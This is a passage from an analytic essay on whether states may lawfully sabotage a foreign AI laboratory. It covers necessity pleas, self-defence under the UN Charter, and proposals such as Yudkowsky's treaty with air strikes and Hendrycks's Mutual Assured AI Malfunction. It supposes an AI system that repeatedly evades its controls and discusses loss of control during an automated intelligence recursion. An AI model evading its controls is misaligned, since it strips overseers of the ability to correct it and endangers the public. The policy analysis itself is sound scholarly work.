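As in Gross's model, the ban stays and the interrogator acts at his own risk. However, he does not have to admit anything publicly, and prosecutors decide whether his plea ever reaches a court. In 2017, the High Court refused to order a criminal investigation into the interrogation of Assad Abu Ghosh, whom Shin Bet suspected of knowing about a planned attack. It accepted that necessity could protect his interrogators, and that they could consult their superiors under internal guidelines before using force. In 2018,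 it reached a similar result in the case of Firas Tbeish, although his interrogators were looking for hidden weapons rather than trying to stop a particular attack.

Rights groups quoted in ZNetwork's *Israel’s Shin Bet to face first ever torture probe* complained that a new Supreme Court decision had changed the rules in Shin Bet's favour. The criticism seems fair. If interrogators can consult their superiors under standing guidelines and expect prosecutors to accept a plea of necessity, they have something close to permission in advance.

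Interrogators have had little reason to fear a trial. Ten years after the 1999 ruling, the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel (PCATI), a campaign group, found that hundreds of complaints had led to no criminal investigations, according to Scoop's *Complaints of Torture and no Investigation*. The High Court later upheld the complaints procedure even though nearly 600 complaints had still produced no investigation, +972 Magazine reported. PCATI's *Ensuring such atrocities are never repeated* lists more than 1,300 complaints between 2001 and 2021, which led to two criminal investigations and no indictments. In 2026 the UN's Special Rapporteur on torture, Alice Jill Edwards, said in a statement from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) that 1,680 complaints against Israel's intelligence services had led to no indictments.

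A complaint does not prove torture, and some interrogators may have had a good plea of necessity. The unit that examines complaints has also done some investigating. The Jerusalem Post's *Torture or saving lives* reports that it had no director for about a year, until August 2019. The new director had once worked for Shin Bet but had since spent twelve years investigating the police, and PCATI acknowledged that he responded quickly. In one year under him, the unit questioned interrogators several hundred times. This may have made some of them more careful, but an interrogator who knew the overall record would not have expected to go to prison.

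These figures are poor evidence against Gross's full model, because the interrogators did not confess publicly and the public did not judge them. They do count against a version in which prosecutors judge officials privately. Gross's deterrent depends on officials being unsure whether they will be punished, and an interrogator could be almost certain that nobody would charge him.

A case involving soldiers suggests that publicity may not be enough to ensure accountability. Military prosecutors charged several soldiers with seriously abusing a Palestinian detainee at the Sde Teiman detention camp. Shany and Cohen (2026) report in *End of the Sde Teiman Abuse Case* that the army's new chief prosecutor withdrew the charges on 12 March 2026, after a public scandal involving the prosecutor who had filed them. The soldiers were not claiming to have stopped a bomb, so the case did not test the necessity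 defence. But the charges were dropped even though the public knew a great deal about the case. Many Israelis had sided with the soldiers, and the detainee was not a voter whose opinion mattered to politicians.

The allegations now also extend far beyond ticking-bomb cases. In November 2025 the UN Committee against Torture condemned the Hamas attack of October 2023 and said it was deeply concerned about reports of "a de facto State policy of organized and widespread torture" in Israel, according to Scoop's *UN Committee Against Torture Publishes Findings On Albania, Argentina, Bahrain And Israel*. Edwards counted at least 94 reported deaths in custody since that attack, none of them investigated. The war is probably the main reason for the increase, but when it began, the state had not indicted a single interrogator in more than twenty years.

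### Acts that stay secret

Gross considers an illegal act appropriate only if the official discloses it "openly, candidly, and fully". A covert sabotage operation cannot meet that condition while it remains secret, and the public cannot ratify it. By Gross's standard, the leader who ordered it is still liable, but no prosecutor will charge her. Jefferson himself admitted in a private letter, but not in public, that buying Louisiana went beyond the Constitution.

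Gross acknowledges in a footnote that his model doesn't prevent an official from overriding the duty of disclosure too. If an emergency can justify breaking the ban on torture, it can presumably justify keeping the torture secret. The leader in the eight-week case would have a legitimate reason for silence, since a confession might lead the host state to retaliate. Silence would also protect her from prosecution, and she might not know which reason was motivating her.

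Secrecy also weakens the deterrent. Suppose the leader faces the same ten-year sentence as the official, and the same one in five chance of serving it if the public finds out, but there is only a one in ten chance that the public will find out. Her expected sentence falls from two years to about ten weeks. She can reduce it further by hiding the operation better, and she raises it again if she confesses. A legislature could reduce the temptation to hide the operation by allowing ratification only for leaders who come forward themselves, and by making concealment a separate crime with a heavier penalty. This might persuade a leader who expects a leak, but not one who is confident that nobody will talk.

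A sealed record of her order, with a fixed opening date, is more promising. Gross expects the public to judge an emergency after it is over, so the court could open the record when the six-month delay ends. A long wait would make the judgment much less useful. General Andrew Jackson was fined $1,000 for defying a judge in New Orleans in 1815. Congress took 29 years to repay him, and by then he had already served two terms as President.

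Even if the leader confessed promptly and honestly, her own public, the people she was trying to protect, would decide whether to forgive her. The dead guard's neighbours could read her reasons in the newspaper but would have no vote. Gross accepts that ratification at home does not protect a torturer from foreign courts. It presumably would not protect a saboteur from the host state's courts either, and they could treat the operation as murder.

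## Necessity and self-defence in international law

In Gross's model, a leader's own public can forgive her, but not on behalf of the country she attacked. International law governs what states owe each other, and some lawyers think it already contains all the exceptions a state needs. On this view, any good case for disabling a foreign laboratory can be made in legal terms, and a government that lacks one should leave the laboratory alone. The view appeals partly because states settled most of these exceptions before any particular emergency arose.

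### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen count three exceptions in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. A state may use force abroad if the other state consents, if the Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack.

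Consent is unlikely in the eight-week case, since the host government denies that there is any danger. The acting state also can't presume consent by arguing that the host would have agreed if it had seen the secret evidence. Somebody with authority has to give consent freely, so a worried engineer who lets the saboteurs in does not make the operation lawful. Security Council authorisation is also unlikely, because the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies, are permanent members and can veto any resolution to authorise force. Without consent or authorisation, the acting state would have to rely on self-defence.

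### The *Caroline* and imminent attack

The classic statement of when a state may strike first comes from the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American-owned steamer that was carrying recruits and supplies to Canadian rebels. In December 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the ship, and at least one American died. Secretary of State Daniel Webster told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that even then the force must not be excessive. In 1842 the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the principle, and the two governments closed the matter without agreeing whether the attack had met Webster's test.

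The *Caroline* incident resembles the eight-week case more closely than most examples of self-defence do, because the ship belonged to private citizens and the United States was at peace with Britain. A strict reading of Webster's test would rule out the sabotage, because a government with eight weeks has time to deliberate.

Lawyers still disagree about how strictly to read Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some take this to mean that the attack must have begun. Many others would let a state respond to an attack that is about to begin, for example when the enemy's bombers are already on the runway. Preventive self-defence goes further and covers a danger that has not yet developed, such as a weapons programme that might lead to an attack years later.

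In 2002 the administration of George W. Bush argued that states had to adapt the idea of imminence to terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. Two years later, a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted that a state could use force against an imminent attack, but rejected preventive force by a state acting alone against a more distant threat. It said that a state with good evidence of such a threat should take that evidence to the Security Council, because allowing one state to act alone would allow every state to do so. The Council had condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

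Some governments now take a middle position, developed mainly in response to terrorism, that a state may act at its last chance to stop an attack even if the attack is some way off. That would make the timing easier to justify in the eight-week case, since the last chance to disable the facility might come in the third week.

But every version of self-defence requires an attack, and the company is not planning one. If its system escapes, the result could be worse than many wars and still be an accident. Corn and Jensen think it "extremely unlikely" that even China's deliberate national effort to win the AI race would amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, and they conclude that self-defence is not available. The answer might change if the host state intended to use the system as a weapon. Any response would then have to be necessary and proportionate under customary law.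 O'Meara (2025), in *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context*, applies both requirements to self-defence by cyber means as well.

### The plea of necessity

A state that cannot claim self-defence may still plead necessity. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but in 1997 the International Court of Justice treated an earlier and very similar draft of the conditions as customary law, which binds states without one. A state may not plead necessity unless it meets all of them:

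1. Its act is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
2. The act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it wrongs, or of the international community as a whole.
3. The rule it breaks does not exclude the plea.
4. The state has not itself contributed to the situation.

An essential interest can be less than survival, so the plea of necessity covers more kinds of danger than Walzer's supreme emergency. It also requires no wrongdoing by the other state. In 1893, for example, Russia banned seal hunting in an area of the high seas because hunters were about to exterminate the herd. Russia called the ban provisional and offered to negotiate a longer-term agreement with Britain.

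The *Torrey Canyon* is a more plausible case of necessity than most. In March 1967 the Liberian oil tanker ran aground off Cornwall, just outside British waters, and its oil threatened the English coast. After other remedies had failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification, but stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else first. No state protested, and governments later agreed a convention on how to handle similar spills.

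Britain could probably have met every condition for necessity. The oil was plainly visible, bombing the tanker did little harm to Liberia's interests because the ship was already a wreck, and Britain had not caused it to run aground.

### Hungary and the Danube

Hungary unsuccessfully pleaded necessity to justify stopping work required by a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia. The two states had agreed to build a system of dams and power stations on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and later abandoned it, arguing that the project would damage wetlands and threaten Budapest's drinking water.

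The International Court of Justice readily accepted that the environment was an essential interest. Hungary had shown serious uncertainty about what the dams would do, but the court held that the "mere apprehension" of a possible peril was not enough. A committee of Hungary's Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that the data were too poor to evaluate the environmental effects. The court accepted, however, that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable.

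Hungary could also have put gravel back into the riverbed below the dam and treated the river water before people drank it. These alternatives would have cost more than stopping work, but the court did not accept expense as a reason to reject them. The two governments were also negotiating over changes to the project.

Finally, the court found that Hungary had helped bring about the situation it complained of. Hungary had signed the treaty after many scientific studies and had asked for slower construction in 1983, mostly to save money. In 1989 it asked for faster construction, then stopped work three months later. The court therefore said the plea of necessity would have failed even if the danger had been real.

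The judges reached all these conclusions without deciding which country's scientists were right. A government that relies on a disputed forecast may therefore find that its plea fails despite a strong scientific case, if it had other options or helped to cause the danger.

### What the plea cannot excuse

The conditions are strict partly because states have abused the idea. When Germany invaded Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, its chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law. As late as 1990, an arbitration tribunal called the Commission's proposed rule "controversial" in a dispute that arose after French agents bombed and sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in New Zealand.

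Under Article 26, neither necessity nor any other plea can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside. Peremptory norms include the bans on genocide, slavery, torture and aggression. Lawyers dispute whether the whole ban on force is peremptory or only the ban on aggression, the gravest form of illegal force.

That dispute has limited importance here because the Commission did not intend Article 25 to excuse force between states. The Charter regulates force and has its own exceptions. Belgium pleaded necessity when it sent troops to the Congo in 1960, but the Security Council did not discuss the intervention in those terms. An air strike on the AI company's building would therefore have to qualify as self-defence. Necessity could at most cover an operation too mild to count as force.

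Article 27 adds that a state making such a plea must obey the rule again once the emergency ends. The article also leaves open whether the state must compensate those it harmed for their material losses. Hungary conceded that it would have owed Czechoslovakia compensation even if its plea had succeeded. Without compensation, a state could protect itself at the expense of an innocent neighbour. The AI company could presumably ask for the price of its machines. The phrase "material loss" gives much less guidance on what a state would owe the family of somebody killed by accident.

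### The plea in cyberspace

The *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, contains a similar rule. A group of experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, and its second edition appeared in 2017. Under Rule 26, a state may act out of necessity against a grave and imminent peril, cyber or otherwise, to an essential interest if it has no other way to protect that interest. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, a critical essay on the rule in the Texas Law Review, says that the rule and its commentary look clear and convincing "at first glance".

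Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021), in *The plea of necessity*, call the plea an "oft overlooked" response to hostile cyber operations. Its main advantage is that a state need not show that another government is to blame. According to *Plea of necessity*, a reference page from the Estonia-based CCDCOE, a state can use the plea against private groups, and can do so even when its response violates the rights of a country that did nothing wrong. The plea therefore suits the eight-week case, in which the danger comes from a private company.

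Several governments have published their own interpretations of necessity. Germany regards protecting citizens from serious physical harm as an essential interest of every state. The Netherlands says the damage must be imminent and "objectively verifiable", and that inconvenience is not enough. France says its measures would be peaceful. These statements are mostly about responding to cyberattacks, and none of them covers a laboratory that may have an accident.

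### Sabotage that may break no rule

A state needs an exception only if it is breaking a rule. Corn and Jensen argue that some sabotage of Chinese AI development would not break any. They focus on operations that corrupt or block the data AI systems learn from, most of which they think would fall short of a use of force. Many people think Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, was a use of force, though no state has said so.

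For operations that fall short of force, the main restraint Corn and Jensen consider is the rule against intervention. An operation breaks this rule if it is coercive and concerns a matter that a state is entitled to decide for itself. In their view, whether an operation is coercive depends on its intended outcome, so corrupting data in order to dictate China's actions, or to deprive it of a protected power, may be coercive. But they compare sabotage to espionage, which international law does not forbid as such, and conclude that a "carefully crafted" operation might cross no legal threshold. They say they are not advocating such operations.

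The contrary view is that hacking another country's computers can violate its sovereignty even without force or coercion. Britain has denied since 2018 that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations, but other governments disagree. In its statement on necessity, reproduced by CCDCOE, the Netherlands gives offensive cyber operations against another state as an example of an act that is wrongful unless justified. Norway says in its own statement on necessity that an operation to disrupt an attack launched from a third country could violate that country's territorial sovereignty. Neither government would need to plead necessity for such operations if they broke no rule.

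The contrary view seems stronger in the eight-week case. Disabling a facility for six months does far more than spoil some data, and many of the lawyers who treat sovereignty as a rule would count a lasting loss of function as a violation. The operation also looks coercive, because the host government has decided to let the company continue and the saboteurs want to override that decision.

Sending agents across the border would be even harder to defend. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The Royal Navy then swept the area without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence, and in 1949 the International Court of Justice ruled that this violated Albanian sovereignty. Britain had already lost sailors, so its grievance was stronger than that of a state acting against a project that has not yet caused harm.

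### Countermeasures and the duty to regulate

A state that has suffered a legal wrong may break one of its own obligations to the wrongdoer, without using force, to make the wrongdoer stop or pay for the damage. This response, called a countermeasure, must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

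In the Danube dispute, Czechoslovakia went ahead on its own territory after Hungary stopped work, and in October 1992 it diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the river's water into a canal for its power station. The International Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken the treaty first, but that taking control of so much of a shared river was a disproportionate response to that breach.

In the eight-week case, it is hard to find any legal wrong. A state is not automatically responsible for what a private company does, and Corn and Jensen think AI research usually does not amount to unlawful intervention. Countermeasures would be possible if the host state had a legal duty to control the company.

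Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges states to act against the risk that AI could cause human extinction, even though experts disagree about how likely that is. They derive this duty from the human right to life combined with the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties contain. In the 1992 Rio Declaration's wording of the principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They regard it as a general principle of international law that now extends beyond the environment.

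Some judicial decisions support taking precautions against uncertain risks. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring deep-sea mining companies must take precautions when there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the evidence is insufficient. In another case, the tribunal said that prudence requires states to exchange information about risks. If that duty applied to AI, the acting state could at least demand to see the company's test results.

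The argument has two weak points. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the precautionary principle's exact obligations are unclear, and they cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel that found no authoritative ruling recognising it as general international law. The right to life also has limits, because human rights treaties mainly oblige a state to protect people under its own jurisdiction, and the people in danger may live outside it.

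If the duty exists and the host government has breached it by refusing even to inspect the company, the acting state could suspend a trade agreement or withhold technical cooperation until it did. Sabotage fits less well as a countermeasure because it would do the host government's job instead of pressing the government to do it, and the damage might be permanent.

The duty to regulate also requires much less evidence than the plea of necessity. Plausible signs of danger might oblige the host state to inspect the company, but they would not allow another state to break the law to stop the company. The acting state would have the same duty to regulate its own laboratories.

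### The eight-week case under Article 25

A plea of necessity would be strongest for a cyber operation that disables the machines without killing anyone, because an explosion might well count as a use of force. The acting state could easily identify an essential interest, since a system beyond anyone's control could endanger its whole population. A danger eight weeks away would probably count as imminent.

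Proving the danger would be much harder. Article 25 tolerates some uncertainty about the future, but the evidence reasonably available at the time must clearly establish the peril. A warning from one source inside the company would be closer to Hungary's fears about the Danube than to the oil spill off Cornwall. Company records would be far stronger evidence if they showed that the system repeatedly evaded its controls and that managers decided to continue.

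The operation must also be the only way to avert the danger, so the government would first have to try every lawful approach possible within eight weeks. Even then, the saboteurs could do only what is necessary to avert the danger. If a two-month shutdown would give inspectors enough time, the plea would not cover a six-month one.

The host state could reply that the sabotage seriously impairs an essential interest of its own. The loss of one company's output for six months probably wouldn't meet that standard, but it might if the same machines also ran hospital systems or a payments network. The host could also point to the international community's interest in preventing a cycle of sabotage between nuclear powers.

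It is unclear who would decide such a dispute. The International Court of Justice has said that a state is not the sole judge of whether it can plead necessity, but the court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In 1995 Canada seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas to protect fish stocks that it said were close to extinction. Spain sued, but the court ruled that it had no jurisdiction and never decided whether the seizure was lawful. A government that keeps its sabotage secret avoids the risk of being sued.

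The last condition could defeat the plea even if the state met all the others. If the acting state is racing to build the same technology, the host can argue that it helped to create the peril. Competition from its laboratories may have pushed the company to skip tests, and its government may have refused an agreement to slow down. The contribution has to be substantial, and the acting state could answer that the company chose its own safety measures. But its position would resemble that of Hungary, which had asked for faster construction shortly before declaring the project too dangerous to finish. A country with no advanced AI industry would be less open to this objection, though it would probably also be less able to carry out the operation.

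## The case for covert or forcible action against AI projects

International law would excuse the sabotage of a foreign AI company only in a few narrow cases. Some writers on catastrophic risk think governments should be ready to act outside those cases, and others predict that governments will do so regardless of the law.

### Bostrom's last resort

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that states should stay ready for pre-emptive action against a technology that could wipe out humanity. He gave an example from nanotechnology, in which a laboratory has built a machine that can assemble objects atom by atom. The machine could also make tiny self-copying devices that would destroy all life, and a defence against them would take much longer to develop. Other laboratories will soon catch up. Most countries agree to regulate the machines, but a few refuse, and persuasion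 fails.

Bostrom thinks a powerful state or a coalition should then use force to make them comply. In his view, the need to save humanity overrides the normal ban on violating sovereignty. The force should be no greater than the danger requires, and the attackers might owe compensation to the country's people, many of whom did nothing wrong.

This is close to the legal plea of necessity, but that plea does not excuse force between states, and Bostrom wants to permit a military strike. He also claims that a government commits aggression if it presses ahead with such a technology without proper regulation, because it endangers the world more than if it fired several nuclear missiles in random directions. If that were right, the strike would be self-defence. The comparison of risks may be fair, but failing to regulate a laboratory is not a use of force.

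Bostrom wants people to accept this reasoning in advance, because a democracy will struggle to act before it has seen what is at stake, and the first demonstration might kill everyone. That danger also prevents anyone from testing the forecast first. In his example everyone can already predict what the devices would do, but in the eight-week case the two governments disagree about what the technology would do.

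### A treaty with air strikes behind it

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in *TIME* magazine that governments agree to ban the training of the most powerful AI systems everywhere, including by their own militaries. They would also track sales of advanced AI chips. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes his best-known line, that countries in the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside it built one. Yudkowsky also wrote that they should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban.

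Yudkowsky returned to the subject in April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that only lawful force by states can stop superhuman AI, and that such force differs from other violence because people can predict and avoid it. In one example, North Korea builds a data centre with stolen chips. The United States and China would tell North Korea to shut it down and, if North Korea refused, would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, and he doesn't think the possibility should prevent the strike.

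He argues that private violence would not work because, if one company closed, others would buy the chips and hire the researchers, and AI would keep advancing. He concludes that a ban has to apply everywhere to save anyone.

This reasoning also counts against most covert operations by states. Yudkowsky wants an air strike only to protect a ban that is otherwise working, whereas the saboteurs in the eight-week case would disable one company in an industry with no ban. A commenter on his essay replied that delays add up, since closing a leading laboratory could gain months for legislation or safety research. This is the best argument for the sabotage, but it holds only if no other company is close behind.

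Other commenters doubted Yudkowsky's contrast between lawful states and unlawful individuals. One pointed out that the English Parliament claimed to be defending rules that Charles I had broken when it fought him, so the established authority isn't always on the side of the law. Another, who lives in Russia, wrote that the laws there are so broad that everyone breaks them and the government can punish anyone. Nobody can avoid that sort of violence by learning the rules. Nobody can avoid covert action that way either, because it comes without a published rule or a warning. By Yudkowsky's own test, it therefore has more in common with a private attack than with law enforcement.

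One commenter asked what people should do if the law refuses to act, given how much money AI companies can spend on politics. Another answered that private groups could not defeat the American and Chinese armed forces, and that winning in the legislature would be much easier. Another worry was that governments will agree to a ban only after a disaster, as they did with nuclear arms control after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis. Yudkowsky would use the years before then to build a coalition, but that would do little to help a government that has only eight weeks to act.

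A strike on a member of such a treaty would rest on consent that member gave in advance. North Korea has not consented, and a treaty can't take away the rights of a state that never joined. But if the United States and China both supported the ban, neither would veto a Security Council resolution to enforce it. The Council could then authorise the strike unless Britain, France or Russia vetoed it. Without a resolution, the treaty's members would have to claim self-defence or rely on Bostrom's argument.

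### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten one another's AI projects even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), concerns superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

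Proponents of such action think a rival's attempt to build superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the attempt succeeds. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it could develop weapons that cancel out other countries' nuclear deterrents, and then dictate terms to those countries.

The threat could grow quickly because of what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year, and a rival that started slightly behind might never catch up. The paper also says that a full-speed recursion would probably end in a loss of control. Officials who feared losing the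 race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of that. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three in a million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

A state that sees a rival start a recursion will therefore want to stop it. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe escalating responses, from spying through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. Because large AI projects are hard to hide or protect, each state has to assume that its rivals could disable its project before it is finished, and this is supposed to deter it from attempting one.

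They propose several measures to keep such attacks from turning into a war. States should make clear in advance how they would escalate their responses, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a larger attack. They should build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Inspections would help states distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. States might also set up joint off-switches. Remote sites would protect people living nearby, but not the forty people inside the facility in the eight-week case.

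### A forecast and a claim of right

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as the situation the leading AI powers are already in. To that extent, it is a forecast and relies on no legal or moral exception. But a forecast that states will sabotage one another's AI projects doesn't show that they are permitted to.

But the paper also recommends keeping the standoff going. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that they could not tell whether the paper was predicting mutual sabotage or endorsing it. A defender of the paper conceded in the comments that it could have been clearer, and argued that states should work to preserve the mutual vulnerability of their AI projects.

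The paper's chapter on deterrence doesn't specify who in a government must approve an attack, or who is accountable if it kills a guard or hits the wrong project. Deterrence can work without these answers because a rival only has to believe the attack will come, but a head of government who has to order the attack would need them.

The case for MAIM later included the claim that states have a right to use sabotage in self-defence. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance. They think other states could treat its attempt as an act of war, and they expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger.

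Current law does not treat starting a recursion as an act of war, since building a computer system isn't an armed attack. The claim that it is an act of war is most persuasive about a government that means to subdue its rivals, which is not the danger in the eight-week case. If the claim were accepted, China could also assert a right to sabotage American companies. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and the two whose leaders they quote, Anthropic and OpenAI, are American.

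### Red lines that are hard to see

A threat deters only if the rival knows what will trigger it and the threatening state can tell when the trigger has occurred. MIRI doubts that MAIM meets either condition. Full automation of AI research comes so late that other states would have very little time to respond. Progress before that point is gradual, so a state can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a confrontation. AI developers themselves can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service has even less chance of doing so.

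Hendrycks and his co-authors hope to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish breaches it cannot detect, and it needs the inspections to detect them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line. They say that in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. States could begin with espionage and add inspections later, which partly resolves the circularity. They also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet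 would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia is still deterred.

These examples all involve events that are hard to miss, such as a blackout or a jet in the wrong airspace, but from outside, the start of a recursion might look like normal work at a busy AI company. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that laws rely on vague words like "reasonable". That works partly because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Under MAIM, each state would decide for itself whether its rival had crossed the line.

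### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

MIRI also thinks sabotage would only slow a project down. The Stuxnet attack on Iran probably affected about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about an AI race, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, but MIRI's analyst had not yet seen even physical strikes halt AI development, though he admits the sample is small.

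Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Rehman and colleagues that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. If so, a state would lose little by pursuing the project.

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would be worth 100 times what the project costs, and that sabotage can only destroy the project. A government that weighs only expected gains and losses will go ahead unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 99 per cent chance of succeeding. If its rivals would also do further damage worth ten times the project's cost, a chance above 90 per cent is enough to deter it. MIRI accepts that cautious leaders might give up at lower odds. But the example shows why MIRI expects states to end up threatening targets beyond the AI project, which is much more likely to start a war.

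Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even against a state determined to continue. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones, and it would have to spend money on protection that could have gone to research. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, other states would at least have learned its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". That is not very reassuring, because the next steps on the escalation ladder are physical strikes and wider hostilities.

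### Whether the standoff would last

Wildeford and Delaney list the features that make nuclear deterrence stable. Everyone can see a missile launch and knows who is responsible, and the country under attack can almost certainly hit back. They doubt that any of this holds for AI.

Wildeford and Delaney also think other threats could deter the saboteurs. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could reject MAIM by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

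Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these critics take the comparison with nuclear weapons too literally. MAIM relies on pre-emption, not retaliation, and the fear of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who attacked it. They add that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous without MAIM too. They are right that anonymous attacks can deter, but anonymity makes accountability much harder. If nobody knows who wrecked the facility, the families of the dead have nobody to sue, and the host government may retaliate against the wrong country.

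Delaney later put numbers on the forecast, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
2. If so, China delays American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or strikes (about 60 per cent).
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

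Multiplying these estimates gives a chance of about 25 per cent. They are one researcher's guesses, but a useful corrective to the word "assured". Delaney separately considers whether anyone should want this outcome. The answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard AI is to control, and how much better or worse it would be for the two countries to share the future than for one to dominate it.

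One awkward policy on his list for people who favour MAIM is that AI companies should not have the strongest possible security, because rival governments need to be able to see and interfere with what happens inside them.

### Mutual threats or an agreed halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI, see the same difficulty in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In one, "Threat of Sabotage", AI advances slowly because countries threaten to interfere with one another's projects. For this to work, security would have to be good enough to stop terrorists from stealing the systems but poor enough for rival governments to get in. Those governments would also have to notice a forbidden project and stop it before it produced anything dangerous.

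Barnett and Scher prefer what they call "Off Switch and Halt". Governments would first build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and would later use them. Their ratings of the two scenarios differ most on the risk of war:

| Risk | Threat of Sabotage | Off Switch and Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Medium | Low |
| Misuse | Low | Low |
| War between great powers | High | Low |
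| Lasting tyranny or other harmful conditions | Medium | Medium |

These are the judgments of two people who already favour a halt, but their reason for the first row is good. Rivals who sabotage each other mainly to avoid being dominated may relax once they trust each other not to attempt domination. Both could then rush ahead for economic reasons and lose control of what they build.

A halt is much harder to bring about, and Barnett and Scher admit that it isn't politically possible now. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of cheating. Barnett and Scher would address part of this objection by building the monitoring first. MIRI's critique of MAIM similarly suggests restricting the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which other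 countries can observe more easily than a line of research.

The two camps' proposals overlap. Barnett and Scher say that a sabotage standoff with enough inspections and fewer data centres would resemble their off switch. Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of sabotage as a way to make reluctant states accept inspections and, eventually, enforceable agreements. They disagree mainly about whether the threats or the agreement should come first.

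That order matters a great deal in the eight-week case. If the host state had already agreed to a joint off-switch and the conditions for using it, the shutdown would rest on its consent. Nobody would have to break into the facility, and the forty people could go home before the shutdown.

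## How far a hazardous AI project resembles a ticking bomb

Supporters of action against foreign AI projects describe a danger so large and so near that lawful methods are too slow, much as defenders of torture describe the bomb in Manhattan. Shue and Luban objected that the torture story assumes away everything a real official would be unsure of. To justify disabling the facility in the eight-week case, a government would need five similar premises:

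1. The danger is real.
2. It is close.
3. The state has the right target.
4. Disabling the target will avert the danger.
5. Nothing else will.

### Whether the danger is real

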